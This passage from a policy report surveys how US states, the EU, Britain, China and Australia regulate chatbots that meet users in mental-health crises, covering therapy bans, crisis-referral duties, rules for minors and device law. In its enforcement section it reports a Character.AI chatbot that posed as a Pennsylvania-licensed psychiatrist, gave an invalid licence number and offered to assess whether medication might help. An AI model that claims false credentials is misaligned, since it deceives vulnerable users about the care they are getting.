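Most of the bans depend on how a company presents its product or what it built the product to do. Tennessee's law applies to a company that represents its AI as a qualified professional, and OpenAI makes no such claim. Nevada's applies to a system "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would be professional care if a person provided it. *AI regulation in Nevada*, a guide from the state's social work association, NASW Nevada, lists chatbots posing as therapists as an example of what the law forbids.

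A regulator could reply that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT for conversations about suicide and psychosis, and has published a benchmark for them. This is the same design argument as in device law, and OpenAI would again answer that it was making a general product safer. That answer is stronger here because Nevada's test is whether the company programmed the system to provide care, whereas under the FDA's regulation design is only one piece of evidence among several. Nevada also protects self-help products that don't purport to offer professional care.

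How a chatbot describes itself is a separate risk. Nevada forbids a company to "knowingly cause or program" its system to describe itself as a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. If a user asks ChatGPT to play a therapist and it does, OpenAI probably did not knowingly cause that. A platform that keeps a "Trauma Therapist" persona online after complaints would find it harder to argue that it acted unknowingly.

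Aldhalimi concludes that in states such as Illinois, patients can leave the clinic and use unregulated chatbots instead. This slightly understates the reach of the Illinois act, since section 20(a) applies to any corporation and explicitly mentions internet-based AI. But the conclusion may well hold in practice, because a regulator with limited staff will first pursue apps that advertise therapy.

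### Enforcement, and a veto in California

Lopopolo's July 2026 survey of the state laws lists the fines they allow but reports no case of a state imposing one. The most prominent case came from Pennsylvania, which has no law on AI therapy. A state investigator posing as a patient talked to a Character.AI chatbot called Emilie, which presented itself as a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania, gave a licence number that the state calls invalid and offered to assess whether medication might help. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence and asked the court to stop the company from running its bots as medical providers. The company's response was due by 1 September. Texas had begun investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio under consumer protection law in August 2025, over claims that they marketed themselves as mental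 health tools.

Lopopolo thinks nearly every other state could copy Pennsylvania. This would be easy against a chatbot with a false licence number, since lying about a credential is wrong under almost any law. States would have much weaker grounds against a chatbot that told the sleepless user it was an AI and then misjudged the danger.

California came close to the strictest approach. Padilla's Senate Bill 903 would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy not conducted by a licensed professional, and from advertising it through companion chatbots. Unlike the Illinois and Nevada acts, it also explicitly regulated triage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have limited the use of AI in triage and screening and divided responsibility between clinicians and their employers. The National Union of Healthcare Workers,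 which had complained to state regulators that the health care provider Kaiser Permanente used an algorithm for mental health triage, backed the bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and clinical social workers, gave its position as "support if amended" in its *Bill Analysis* (2026).

TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that the bill would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when every county in the state was short of behavioural health workers. The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. California still has a 2025 law, AB 489, against AI products that imply they hold a health care licence.

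TechNet's objection is the best argument against applying licensing law to routing people to care. Telling someone to see a therapist has never required a licence. Teachers, receptionists and friends do it, and many crisis lines rely partly on trained volunteers to judge how much danger a caller is in. A state that let volunteers do this work but barred software from it would need a reason other than licensing, such as evidence that the software does it worse.

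### Licensing the software itself

If the concern is competence, a state could test the chatbot and license it. *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, by Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra in JAMA Internal Medicine, proposed something like this for medicine in general. It argued that device review works well for software with one narrow task but poorly for AI that can do much of a clinician's job, so regulators might borrow from the way they license clinicians. For a chatbot that does triage, this could mean an examination, a period of supervised work, a defined list of permitted tasks, and a body that could revoke its license.

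Supervised work would matter most, because a language model can pass a written examination and still fail to notice when someone briefly mentions hopelessness. Supervision might even work better for software than for a trainee, since supervisors could review thousands of its conversations before the public used it unsupervised.

Licensing a chatbot would stop resembling licensing a counsellor once the licence was granted. A counsellor remains the same person, but a company may replace its model several times a year, and a board would have to decide which updates need a new test. A board might also be reluctant to withdraw ChatGPT's licence, because doing so could affect millions of people on the same day, rather than one counsellor's caseload. Aldhalimi doubts that licensing boards, made up largely of clinicians and members of the public, have the technical expertise to judge even whether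 a therapist has misused AI, and testing the AI itself would be harder.

Utah has taken a small step in this direction. A supplier that writes a detailed safety policy and files it with the state's consumer protection division gets a defence against claims that its chatbot practised therapy without a licence. The supplier has to describe how licensed clinicians took part in development, but as Aldhalimi points out, the law doesn't define meaningful involvement, so a company could comply with very little of it. The defence therefore gives a company some of the legal protection of a licence without testing whether the chatbot is any good.

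### People who have no clinician

One objection to the bans is that they assume people can choose between a chatbot and a therapist, when many have only the chatbot. About 40% of American adolescents who need mental health care get none, according to figures Aldhalimi cites. The Reason Foundation, the think tank that publishes Reason, argues in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the law could prematurely deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. Defenders of licensing can answer that nobody would accept unlicensed surgeons as the remedy for a shortage of surgeons. That comparison is fair for a chatbot that treats severe depression, but much less so for one that helps somebody find a clinic.

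Events in Illinois so far don't quite fit either side's prediction. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the wellness chatbot Ash had stopped serving people there and was asking those who downloaded it to write to their legislators. ChatGPT remained available. Someone in Chicago with no therapist can therefore still turn to a chatbot when in distress, but fewer purpose-built ones are available. Whether that person is worse off depends on whether apps like Ash handle distress better than ChatGPT does, and the ban isn't based on how well either performs. Aldhalimi similarly criticises the act for making no exception for AI tools the FDA has authorised, and so treating vetted and unvetted devices alike.

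Nobody seems to have measured whether Illinois residents now get more professional care, get less help of any kind, or use ChatGPT more. Researchers could compare appointments, crisis calls and chatbot use in Illinois with those in neighbouring Indiana, Iowa and Wisconsin, which are not on Ruder's list. The ban may also slow research that could answer this question. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited research exemption, on the ground that studies with proper safeguards can advance knowledge without weakening consumer protection.

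## The view that chatbot companies owe users a crisis response

Licensing laws mostly don't apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't present it as therapy. Twelve states have also passed laws that treat the chatbot as a consumer product and require its operator to have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting suicidal statements and pointing the user to help. These laws apply to companion chatbots, roughly those that keep up a human-like relationship with the user, though the definitions differ and some would cover nearly any chatbot.

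### The case for regulating the platform

The main advantage of a crisis-response duty is that a state can enforce it without settling what the chatbot is for. The FDA would have to show that OpenAI intends a medical use, and an Illinois regulator would have to show that ChatGPT provided therapy. A state enforcing a crisis law has to show only that the chatbot fits the law's definition and that its operator lacked a proper protocol.

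People also confide in whatever product they have open, so someone thinking of suicide may tell a chatbot they opened for homework. OpenAI's estimates suggest that more than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to its chatbot. Most large companies already show crisis lines, so the duty adds little to their work, but it stops them from dropping the practice later and binds smaller companies that never adopted it. The duty also leaves chatbots available to people who have no clinician, unlike the Illinois ban on AI therapy.

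Aldhalimi calls this the consumer protection approach and points out that its main weakness is that it does not assess clinical safety. An operator could adopt and publish a protocol and still miss most of the people in danger. These laws also rest on the assumption that crisis messages help the people who see them.

### New York and California

New York's law was the first of these to take effect, in November 2025. *§ 1700. Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) limits the law to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt.

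AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm. When they detect either, they must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988 or a text line. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during long ones. They do not have to report to the state. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so families cannot. Penalties of up to $15,000 a day go to a suicide prevention fund.

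California's law, in force since January 2026, asks for more. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) works as follows:

1. It covers a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance are exempt.
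2. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users at all without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts.
3. If a user expresses such thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line.
4. The operator must publish its protocol. From July 2027 it must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made.
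5. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law gives no guidance on suitable methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. Clinicians usually ask set questions in a set order, and the evidence supports using the questions that way. Chatbots mostly infer risk from what users write, so that evidence may not apply to them.

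The number of referrals is also a poor measure of safety. Few users are in danger, so most referrals may be false alarms. A company with a better detector would then report fewer referrals and might look less careful. The state also can't learn from the count how many people contacted a crisis line.

### Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis, contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, whose makers market them as companions. But it also cited a Californian teenager's suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. In the same document, the trade group TechNet objected that the bill's definition still included general-purpose models, and asked whether a mock job interview would count as meeting a social need.

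TechNet's reading of the definition is probably right. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and ChatGPT can remember past conversations and respond warmly. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of emotional attachment is evidence that ChatGPT meets social needs for some of them. OpenAI cannot easily use the exemption, because people do not use ChatGPT "only" for productivity. OpenAI also supported a 2026 Californian law that uses the same definition and is named after a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT, so it presumably expects the definition to cover ChatGPT.

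New York's 2025 law is harder to apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI could argue that it never designed ChatGPT to simulate a relationship, and that ChatGPT's primary purpose is efficiency even if it has others. A cable and broadband industry group urged California to adopt New York's definition instead, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which suggests that companies consider New York's definition narrower than California's. Oregon's law uses nearly the same three-part test as New York's but exempts only software that operates "solely" for listed purposes, so OpenAI could still make the argument about design but not the one about efficiency.

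Laws in five other states cover general-purpose chatbots much more clearly. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all do that. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, thinks that definitions based on capability, as in California and Washington, may also cover tutors and assistants whose main purpose isn't companionship.

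### The other ten laws

All twelve laws require operators to detect suicidal statements and refer users to help. The ten outside New York and California differ mainly in whom they cover and what happens after the first referral.

| State | Chatbots covered | Crisis duty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Those that sustain a relationship | Must measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods | Already |
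| Washington | Those able to sustain a relationship | Extends to eating disorders; operator publishes the number of referrals | January 2027 |
| Oregon | Those designed to simulate a relationship | 988 referral, then further intervention if the user continues; yearly public report | January 2027 |
| Georgia | Those that sustain a relationship | Must escalate repeated or severe signs of crisis | 2027 |
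| Rhode Island | Those that sustain a relationship | Detection and referral | 2027 |
| Colorado | Any that simulates conversation | Must escalate repeated or severe signs of crisis | 2027 |
| Connecticut | Any that simulates conversation | Detection and referral; separate limits on bots that could offer minors mental health services | 2027 |
| Iowa | Any that simulates conversation | Detection and referral | 2027 |
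| Idaho and Nebraska | Any that simulates conversation | Detection and referral | July 2027 |

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has the most demanding crisis requirements. An operator must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing the 988 number. The act does not define this further intervention, and Gluck thinks it leaves open whether operators must play a more active role than providing resources. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Washington also allows private suits, but Mayer Brown (2026) lists only actual damages, injunctions and legal fees as remedies.

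The user who has hardly slept for weeks, feels hopeless and wants a therapist would probably trigger none of the basic duties. In California, the operator would owe them no referral because they have not expressed suicidal thoughts. Tobey and colleagues say that several of the laws extend to harms such as severe emotional crises, which might include this user's situation. Even those laws would require only a referral to crisis resources, and no law in the group requires the chatbot to find the user a therapist.

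Operators also risk more by showing the 988 number too rarely than by showing it too often. A user who needed it and never saw it may have a legal claim in California or Oregon, but a user who saw it unnecessarily probably does not. A cautious company will therefore show it too often, and annoyed users may learn to ignore it.

### New rules for minors

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, 2026), an operator that decides a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a streamlined connection to 988 or a similar line, or do both. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026)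 says operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the enacted text lets them offer the crisis line instead. Notifying the parent must not risk serious harm to the child, and the child must be told about the notice. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

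Most of these duties start in July 2027. Operators will also have to assess risks to children before releasing a new model and, from 2029, commission independent audits, though companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and harmed children can sue for actual damages. An operator that doesn't determine a user's age must give everyone the protections meant for children.

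New York's law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October, starts sooner, in January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) avoids the earlier argument about companionship because it covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. It exempts research and efficiency tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so ChatGPT is not exempt. It prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Operators must check adults' ages before offering them these features, so adults who skip the check will also get the restricted version.

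Several of the prohibitions are sensible in a crisis, such as the one on discouraging a child from seeking professional help. Two others could make a crisis harder to detect. A chatbot may not ask unsolicited questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response, and it may not use health information that the minor gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Suppose a 16-year-old in Buffalo tells a chatbot on Monday that everything feels hopeless, and on Wednesday asks it to find a therapist. A good school counsellor would ask about Monday's remark, but the chatbot would probably break the law if it did. Adam's Law also limits what chatbots can remember about minors, but it makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe.

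New York's new law leaves the 2025 crisis law in place, but that doesn't fully solve the problem. If ChatGPT is outside the 2025 definition, New York will forbid it to use a teenager's earlier warning signs without requiring it to look for new ones, though it will still be barred from endorsing or facilitating suicide. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, quotes Gluck's complaint that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Supporters reasonably defend the limit on memory on the grounds that a chatbot that recalls a lonely teenager's troubles is also better at making the teenager depend on it. An exception like California's would have met both concerns.

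### China's draft rules

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed draft measures on human-like interactive AI services that would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The provider would also have had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally, so the provider of a general-purpose assistant might have disputed whether the rules applied. Chinese regulators often revise drafts after consultation, so the draft alone does not establish that providers must now have a human take over.

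The twelve American laws stop well short of this, since the minimum they share is a message that refers the user elsewhere. One reason is probably cost. OpenAI's published rate implies that 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT. If a human spent 20 minutes with each, the company would need about 12,500 full-time staff, not counting false alarms. A smaller service could manage human takeover more easily. Such a duty would also need trained staff, because an untrained moderator would not obviously do better than the chatbot.

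### When a state requires what the FDA might regulate

Critics who see chatbots as medical devices object chiefly to software that judges how much danger a person is in, but the crisis laws require some of that judgement. The FDA lists showing the 988 number as a non-device function, but a chatbot has to decide who should see it. California requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts, Oregon's law calls for clinical expertise in deciding the next step, and Adam's Law depends on whether a threat is credible and imminent. If the FDA treats suicide detection as a device function, as the consultancy Innolitics expects, a company's careful compliance with California's law could create evidence that its chatbot has a medical purpose.

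Adam's Law requires operators to respond to imminent threats, but also to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's mental health unless the FDA regulates it as a device. The legislature must have thought that detecting a threat falls short of diagnosis. It also specified that the law does not require anyone to violate federal law, so an operator could argue that the duty to respond would no longer apply if the FDA ever considered threat detection to be diagnosis.

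The FDA could remove much of the conflict by announcing that it will not treat a safeguard required by state law as evidence of intended use. It already has a similar policy on safety warnings about unapproved uses of authorised drugs, and a legal obligation is a good explanation for a design choice that would otherwise look medical. This should cover detecting explicit statements and showing a crisis line. The explanation would be weaker for a chatbot that also sorted users into those who need help tonight and those who can wait a week, because most of the laws don't require that.

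Utah's exemption for software that only directs people to a human therapist offers a model for a statutory line. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* quotes the exemption as allowing the software to analyse what a person writes in order to direct them. A federal version would exempt this routing from device rules even when it was done badly.

A better division would let states impose the duty to respond while a federal body tests whether the software detects danger well enough. States could then accept a passing result as proof that the method is evidence-based, which would fill the gap in California's law. However, federal device law bars states from setting device requirements that differ from federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied that bar to a device that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. If a chatbot's triage went through the same process, its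 maker might argue that state crisis laws no longer applied to the chatbot. Congress or the FDA would have to preserve those laws expressly.

### The federal threat to state laws

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on AI is a more immediate threat to the crisis laws. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on interstate commerce and free speech grounds. It also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. An executive order does not override state law the way an act of Congress can, so the crisis laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

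Aldhalimi argues that the order set the stage for a court challenge to Colorado's first general AI law, which the state then replaced with a weaker one, and that safety protocols in Utah, New York and Nevada could be challenged next. Crisis laws may be easier to defend than that comparison suggests. The order told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave child safety protections in place, though that exception applies only to the proposed law, not to the task force. A required reference to 988 is also short and factual, whereas New York's ban on flattery and personal opinions restricts what a chatbot can express and so is more open to a free speech challenge.

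So far the order has not stopped states from legislating, and California and New York signed their laws on minors nine and ten months after it. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their ordinary consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. These suits do not depend on the definition of a companion chatbot, so states could still bring them even if a court struck down every law in the table.

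Congress has not passed a substitute for the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that October, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and penalise companies whose chatbots encourage suicide. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) also mentions a federal CHATBOT Act among efforts to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. In late October 2026 Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and neither bill appears to have become law since. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the month the Washington and Oregon laws take effect.

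## How Europe, Britain and Australia decide what counts as a device

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the United States in January 2026, it held it back from Britain and the European Union. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that the company still had compliance measures to complete there. These may have concerned data protection as well as device law, since the new product read medical records. Ordinary ChatGPT stayed available, so people in Britain could still describe their symptoms to it and get an answer.

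American device law judges a product's intended use by what its maker says about it, how it is designed and how it is known to be used. The EU, Britain and Australia give more weight to the maker's statements, though Britain also checks them against what people do with the product. A company that disclaims any medical purpose therefore has a better argument in Europe than in the United States. It also faces a greater risk in Europe if that argument fails, because the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's policy of not enforcing device rules on simple triage software.

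### What a maker says in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The MDR also lists prediction and prognosis, which the American definition does not mention. "Intended purpose" means the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and statements, and in its clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention the manufacturer's knowledge of what customers do.

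The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in 2012, under the law that preceded the MDR. BioSemi sold a system for recording the brain's electrical activity, and a competitor, Brain Products, argued that the system needed certification as a device. The court held that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. By contrast, the American court that discounted a glove maker's denials relied on who was buying the gloves.

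The main guidance on software is the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of representatives of the member states, revised in June 2025. It is not legally binding. Its test for software comes down to three questions:

1. Does the software do something with data other than storage, archiving, communication or simple search?
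2. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
3. Does the manufacturer intend a medical purpose?

Suppose the sleepless user who wants a therapist is in Munich. Finding therapists by district and insurer is a simple search, so it fails the first question. Asking about suicidal thoughts and then advising the user to get help tonight passes the first two questions, so the outcome depends on the company's purpose for the software. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's explanation of the guidance, concludes that the answer depends almost entirely on what a company claims its software does, not on how the software works.

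The 2025 revision changed little of substance, according to Sobande (2025), but it emphasised that each module of a product needs its own clearly defined purpose. OpenAI could try to use this by declaring a medical purpose for its health tab alone. It would then have to explain why the same kind of question has a medical purpose in that tab but not in another.

Classifying software by its maker's claims can also hurt the maker. A European regulator could read OpenAI's June 2026 announcement about recognising urgent cases as a promotional statement about triage. *Software under the medical devices regulations*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, states that clinical evidence must support any claim about a device's medical purpose, in advertising as well as on the label. If a competitor's chatbot did the same triage but the company never mentioned it, the competitor would be in a safer legal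 position.

### Rule 11

If the chatbot were a device, the MDR's Rule 11 would set its risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers can certify most class I products themselves. For class IIa and above, they need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess devices.

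Read literally, Rule 11 would put nearly all software that detects suicide risk in class III, because a wrong answer could contribute to a death. The MDCG softens this by also considering how directly the information guides a person's care, using a grid adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators.

| The person's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step in care | Software only informs |
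|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The forum counts triage as driving care, so the chatbot's triage is in class IIb if the user in Munich is suicidal and in IIa if they are only exhausted. But a manufacturer has to choose a class before anyone types a message, and under the MDR, the strictest rule that fits the intended purpose applies. Triage for the general public would have to allow for suicidal users, so IIb is the likely minimum.

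In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the MDR. Its new version of Rule 11 would put more software in class I and keep the higher classes for more serious situations. This would help makers of mild wellness and monitoring tools much more than makers of chatbots that judge whether somebody is in danger. The European Parliament and the member states both have to agree before the proposal becomes law, and the existing rule still appears to apply.

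### Triage under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own list of high-risk uses, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The same entry covers software that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, which suggests that the phrase refers to systems that help hospitals and emergency services rank people already asking for urgent help. The user in Munich has asked for a therapist rather than urgent help, although a chatbot that told them to go to an emergency department tonight would be doing triage in the everyday sense.

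The Act also relies on the provider's stated purpose, which it defines in much the same way as the MDR. Many of its duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider or the "deployer", and a person using AI for private, non-professional reasons is not a deployer. A hospital that used a general-purpose chatbot to rank arriving patients could become responsible for a high-risk system, while someone asking the same chatbot for advice at home would not.

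AI also counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. Under Rule 11 that means class IIa and above, so a chatbot whose triage function counted as a device would almost certainly be high-risk. Its provider would then have duties on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. They will apply to the listed uses, including emergency triage, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Commission's proposal on the MDR would also move devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly.

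### The argument that chatbots already need approval

Stephen Gilbert of TU Dresden, Hugh Harvey, Tom Melvin and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that chatbots giving medical advice are already devices. The Digital Medicine Society's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023) summarises their case. They noted that people had quickly started asking chatbots to explain new symptoms and provide therapy-like support. In their view, language models that "enter the realm of medical decision making" become devices and need regulating as such. In TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots*, Gilbert concludes that developers should make chatbots more accurate and show regulators that they are safe and clinically beneficial.

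The argument is attractive because it depends on the kind of help a chatbot gives, whatever the company calls the product. But it is unclear whether a chatbot becomes part of medical decision making when users use it for that purpose or when its maker intends it for that purpose.

If people using a chatbot for medical purposes is enough to make it a device, the MDR's definition is a serious obstacle, because it refers to what the manufacturer supplies and states. The BioSemi judgment supports the same reading. If the maker must also do something to give the chatbot a medical purpose, Gilbert and colleagues' argument is much stronger but covers fewer products. It would cover a chatbot that a company has adapted or promoted for medical advice. It would cover ordinary ChatGPT only if OpenAI's work on urgency and its announcements about health amount to a medical purpose, which is also the dispute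 in the United States.

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had taken the narrower position a few months before the Nature Medicine paper. Its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that models directed only at general purposes, whose developers make no medical claims, are "unlikely to qualify as medical devices". A model is likely to qualify if its developer adapts or directs it towards medical purposes, or claims that people can use it medically.

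A more practical objection is that a general-purpose model can't easily meet device rules. The MHRA agreed that this may be hard, particularly for a company building a device on someone else's model, because the company may not have the documentation that software standards require. But the agency sided with Gilbert and colleagues that difficulty does not exempt anyone. Critics of Gilbert and colleagues need to argue about a chatbot's purpose rather than the difficulty of complying. Improvements in models since 2023 don't refute the pair's claim that a chatbot must be assessed, because they affect only whether it would pass.

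### Britain's two questions

The MHRA published more detailed guidance on mental health software in February 2025 and last updated it in July 2026. Under the MHRA's *Device characterisation, regulatory qualification and classification*, a product is a device only if it has a medical purpose and does enough with the user's data.

A medical purpose requires a clinical task aimed at clinical conditions or symptoms. The agency counts symptom checking, screening, risk assessment and triage as diagnosis, and flagging people and indicating severity as monitoring. The symptoms must be at a level that a clinician could diagnose or would consider relevant. A product for poor sleep has no medical purpose if it is only for people below that level, but it has one if it is also for people whose insomnia might be part of depression. The sleepless user could belong to either group, and the chatbot has no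 information about which when the conversation starts.

In assessing functionality, the MHRA distinguishes software that personalises its output or uses AI from software that stores information, passes it on, shows fixed content or does calculations that users can check. Any function in which AI processes the user's information counts as high functionality, even if it only collects a name and date of birth for a sign-in form.

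| What the chatbot does for the user | Medical purpose | Functionality | Likely result in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books an appointment | No | High, because it uses AI | Not a device |
| Shows a standard depression questionnaire and its scoring | Yes | Low, if tests show that users can check the score | Not a device |
| Asks its own questions, then advises how soon to seek help | Yes, if the product is meant for people with clinical symptoms | High | Device |
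| Detects signs of suicide risk and alerts a relative | Yes, on the same condition | High | Device |

The questionnaire in the MHRA's example is the PHQ-9, which scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3. The user has mentioned two, lost sleep and hopelessness, which could add up to 6 points out of 27, just inside the range for mild depression. One of the other seven questions asks about thoughts of self-harm. Software that asked all nine questions and showed how it calculated the score might not be a device. A chatbot that asked only about self-harm, in its own words, and acted on the answer probably would be, if it had a medical purpose. This distinction is much clearer than those in the FDA's lists, and it conflicts with the argument that the technique should not matter.

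The MHRA makes an exception for sums that users can check, but EU guidance doesn't, so a manufacturer can't use it for a product certified under EU rules. Because Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR, a questionnaire could count as a device in Belfast but not in Leeds. Many app stores treat the United Kingdom as one market, so the MHRA tells makers of devices sold there to satisfy both systems.

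Britain also looks at use more than the EU definition does. The MHRA starts from labels, instructions, advertising and technical documents, but says a product's purpose can also be tested by asking typical users what they understand and monitoring what they do. In one of its examples, a company's website offers an app for well-being, while family doctors regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The company must either have the app regulated as a device or remove the medical suggestions and make sure nobody uses it for a medical purpose.

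OpenAI could never meet that second condition for ChatGPT. On a strict reading, the guidance would make ChatGPT's triage a device because of how people use it, which is close to what Gilbert and colleagues want. But the guidance concerns products that support mental health and well-being, and it doesn't mention general-purpose chatbots. The agency's 2023 post is still its more direct answer on them. The two are consistent if monitoring use is meant to expose a false statement of purpose, and not to assign a purpose to a product that was honestly presented as general. The MHRA has not explained which it means.

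The MHRA's *Non-technical summary* (2025) reports that nearly one in ten people now get health advice from AI chatbots. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) wants regulators to distinguish AI in clinical care from tools that the public uses outside it. BACP's *Our call for clearer AI regulation in mental health* reports that 28% of therapists surveyed had noticed clients receiving unhelpful advice from tools such as ChatGPT. Therapists mostly hear from people who are already in therapy, so the survey can't show how often the advice was good or how many users never sought care.

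British rules are lighter than the EU's once software counts as a device. Britain still uses classification rules from an older EU directive, under which diagnostic software generally moves into class IIa only if it allows "direct diagnosis". Triage that named no condition and only suggested where to go, such as telling the user to call a doctor tomorrow, might stay in class I, where the company certifies the product itself and registers it with the MHRA. For products used by the public, however, an indicative diagnosis may be enough for class IIa, so a chatbot that tells a user they could have signs of depression might need an outside assessor.

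These rules are due to change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, reported on 10 September 2026. Its best-known proposal would let new AI into use in stages, much as learner drivers display L-plates before passing their test (Healthcare Management, *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). The commission also recommended continuous monitoring, more public information about devices and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

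Staged authorisation suits software that changes several times a year, but it helps only with products already brought to the regulator. Enforcement matters more for a chatbot whose maker denies any medical purpose, because the MHRA would have to decide that the denial is wrong before the first stage could begin.

### Australia's exclusion and its review

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), uses a definition that is close to the EU's and includes prediction and prognosis. The TGA does not regulate software that only displays health information, schedules appointments or records symptoms without analysing them. If the sleepless user were in Brisbane, a chatbot could show crisis numbers, list therapists and book a visit without counting as a device. Triage would require analysing symptoms, so whether a chatbot that did it counted as a device would again depend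 on its purpose.

Since 25 February 2021 Australia has also excluded some digital mental health tools that meet the definition of a medical device. The software must follow established clinical practice guidelines and display them for the user to review. An app that delivers a well-known course of cognitive behavioural therapy and cites its source can qualify. The TGA factsheet *Digital mental health software based medical devices* explains that a novel treatment still in trials doesn't qualify, because clinicians have not yet widely accepted it.

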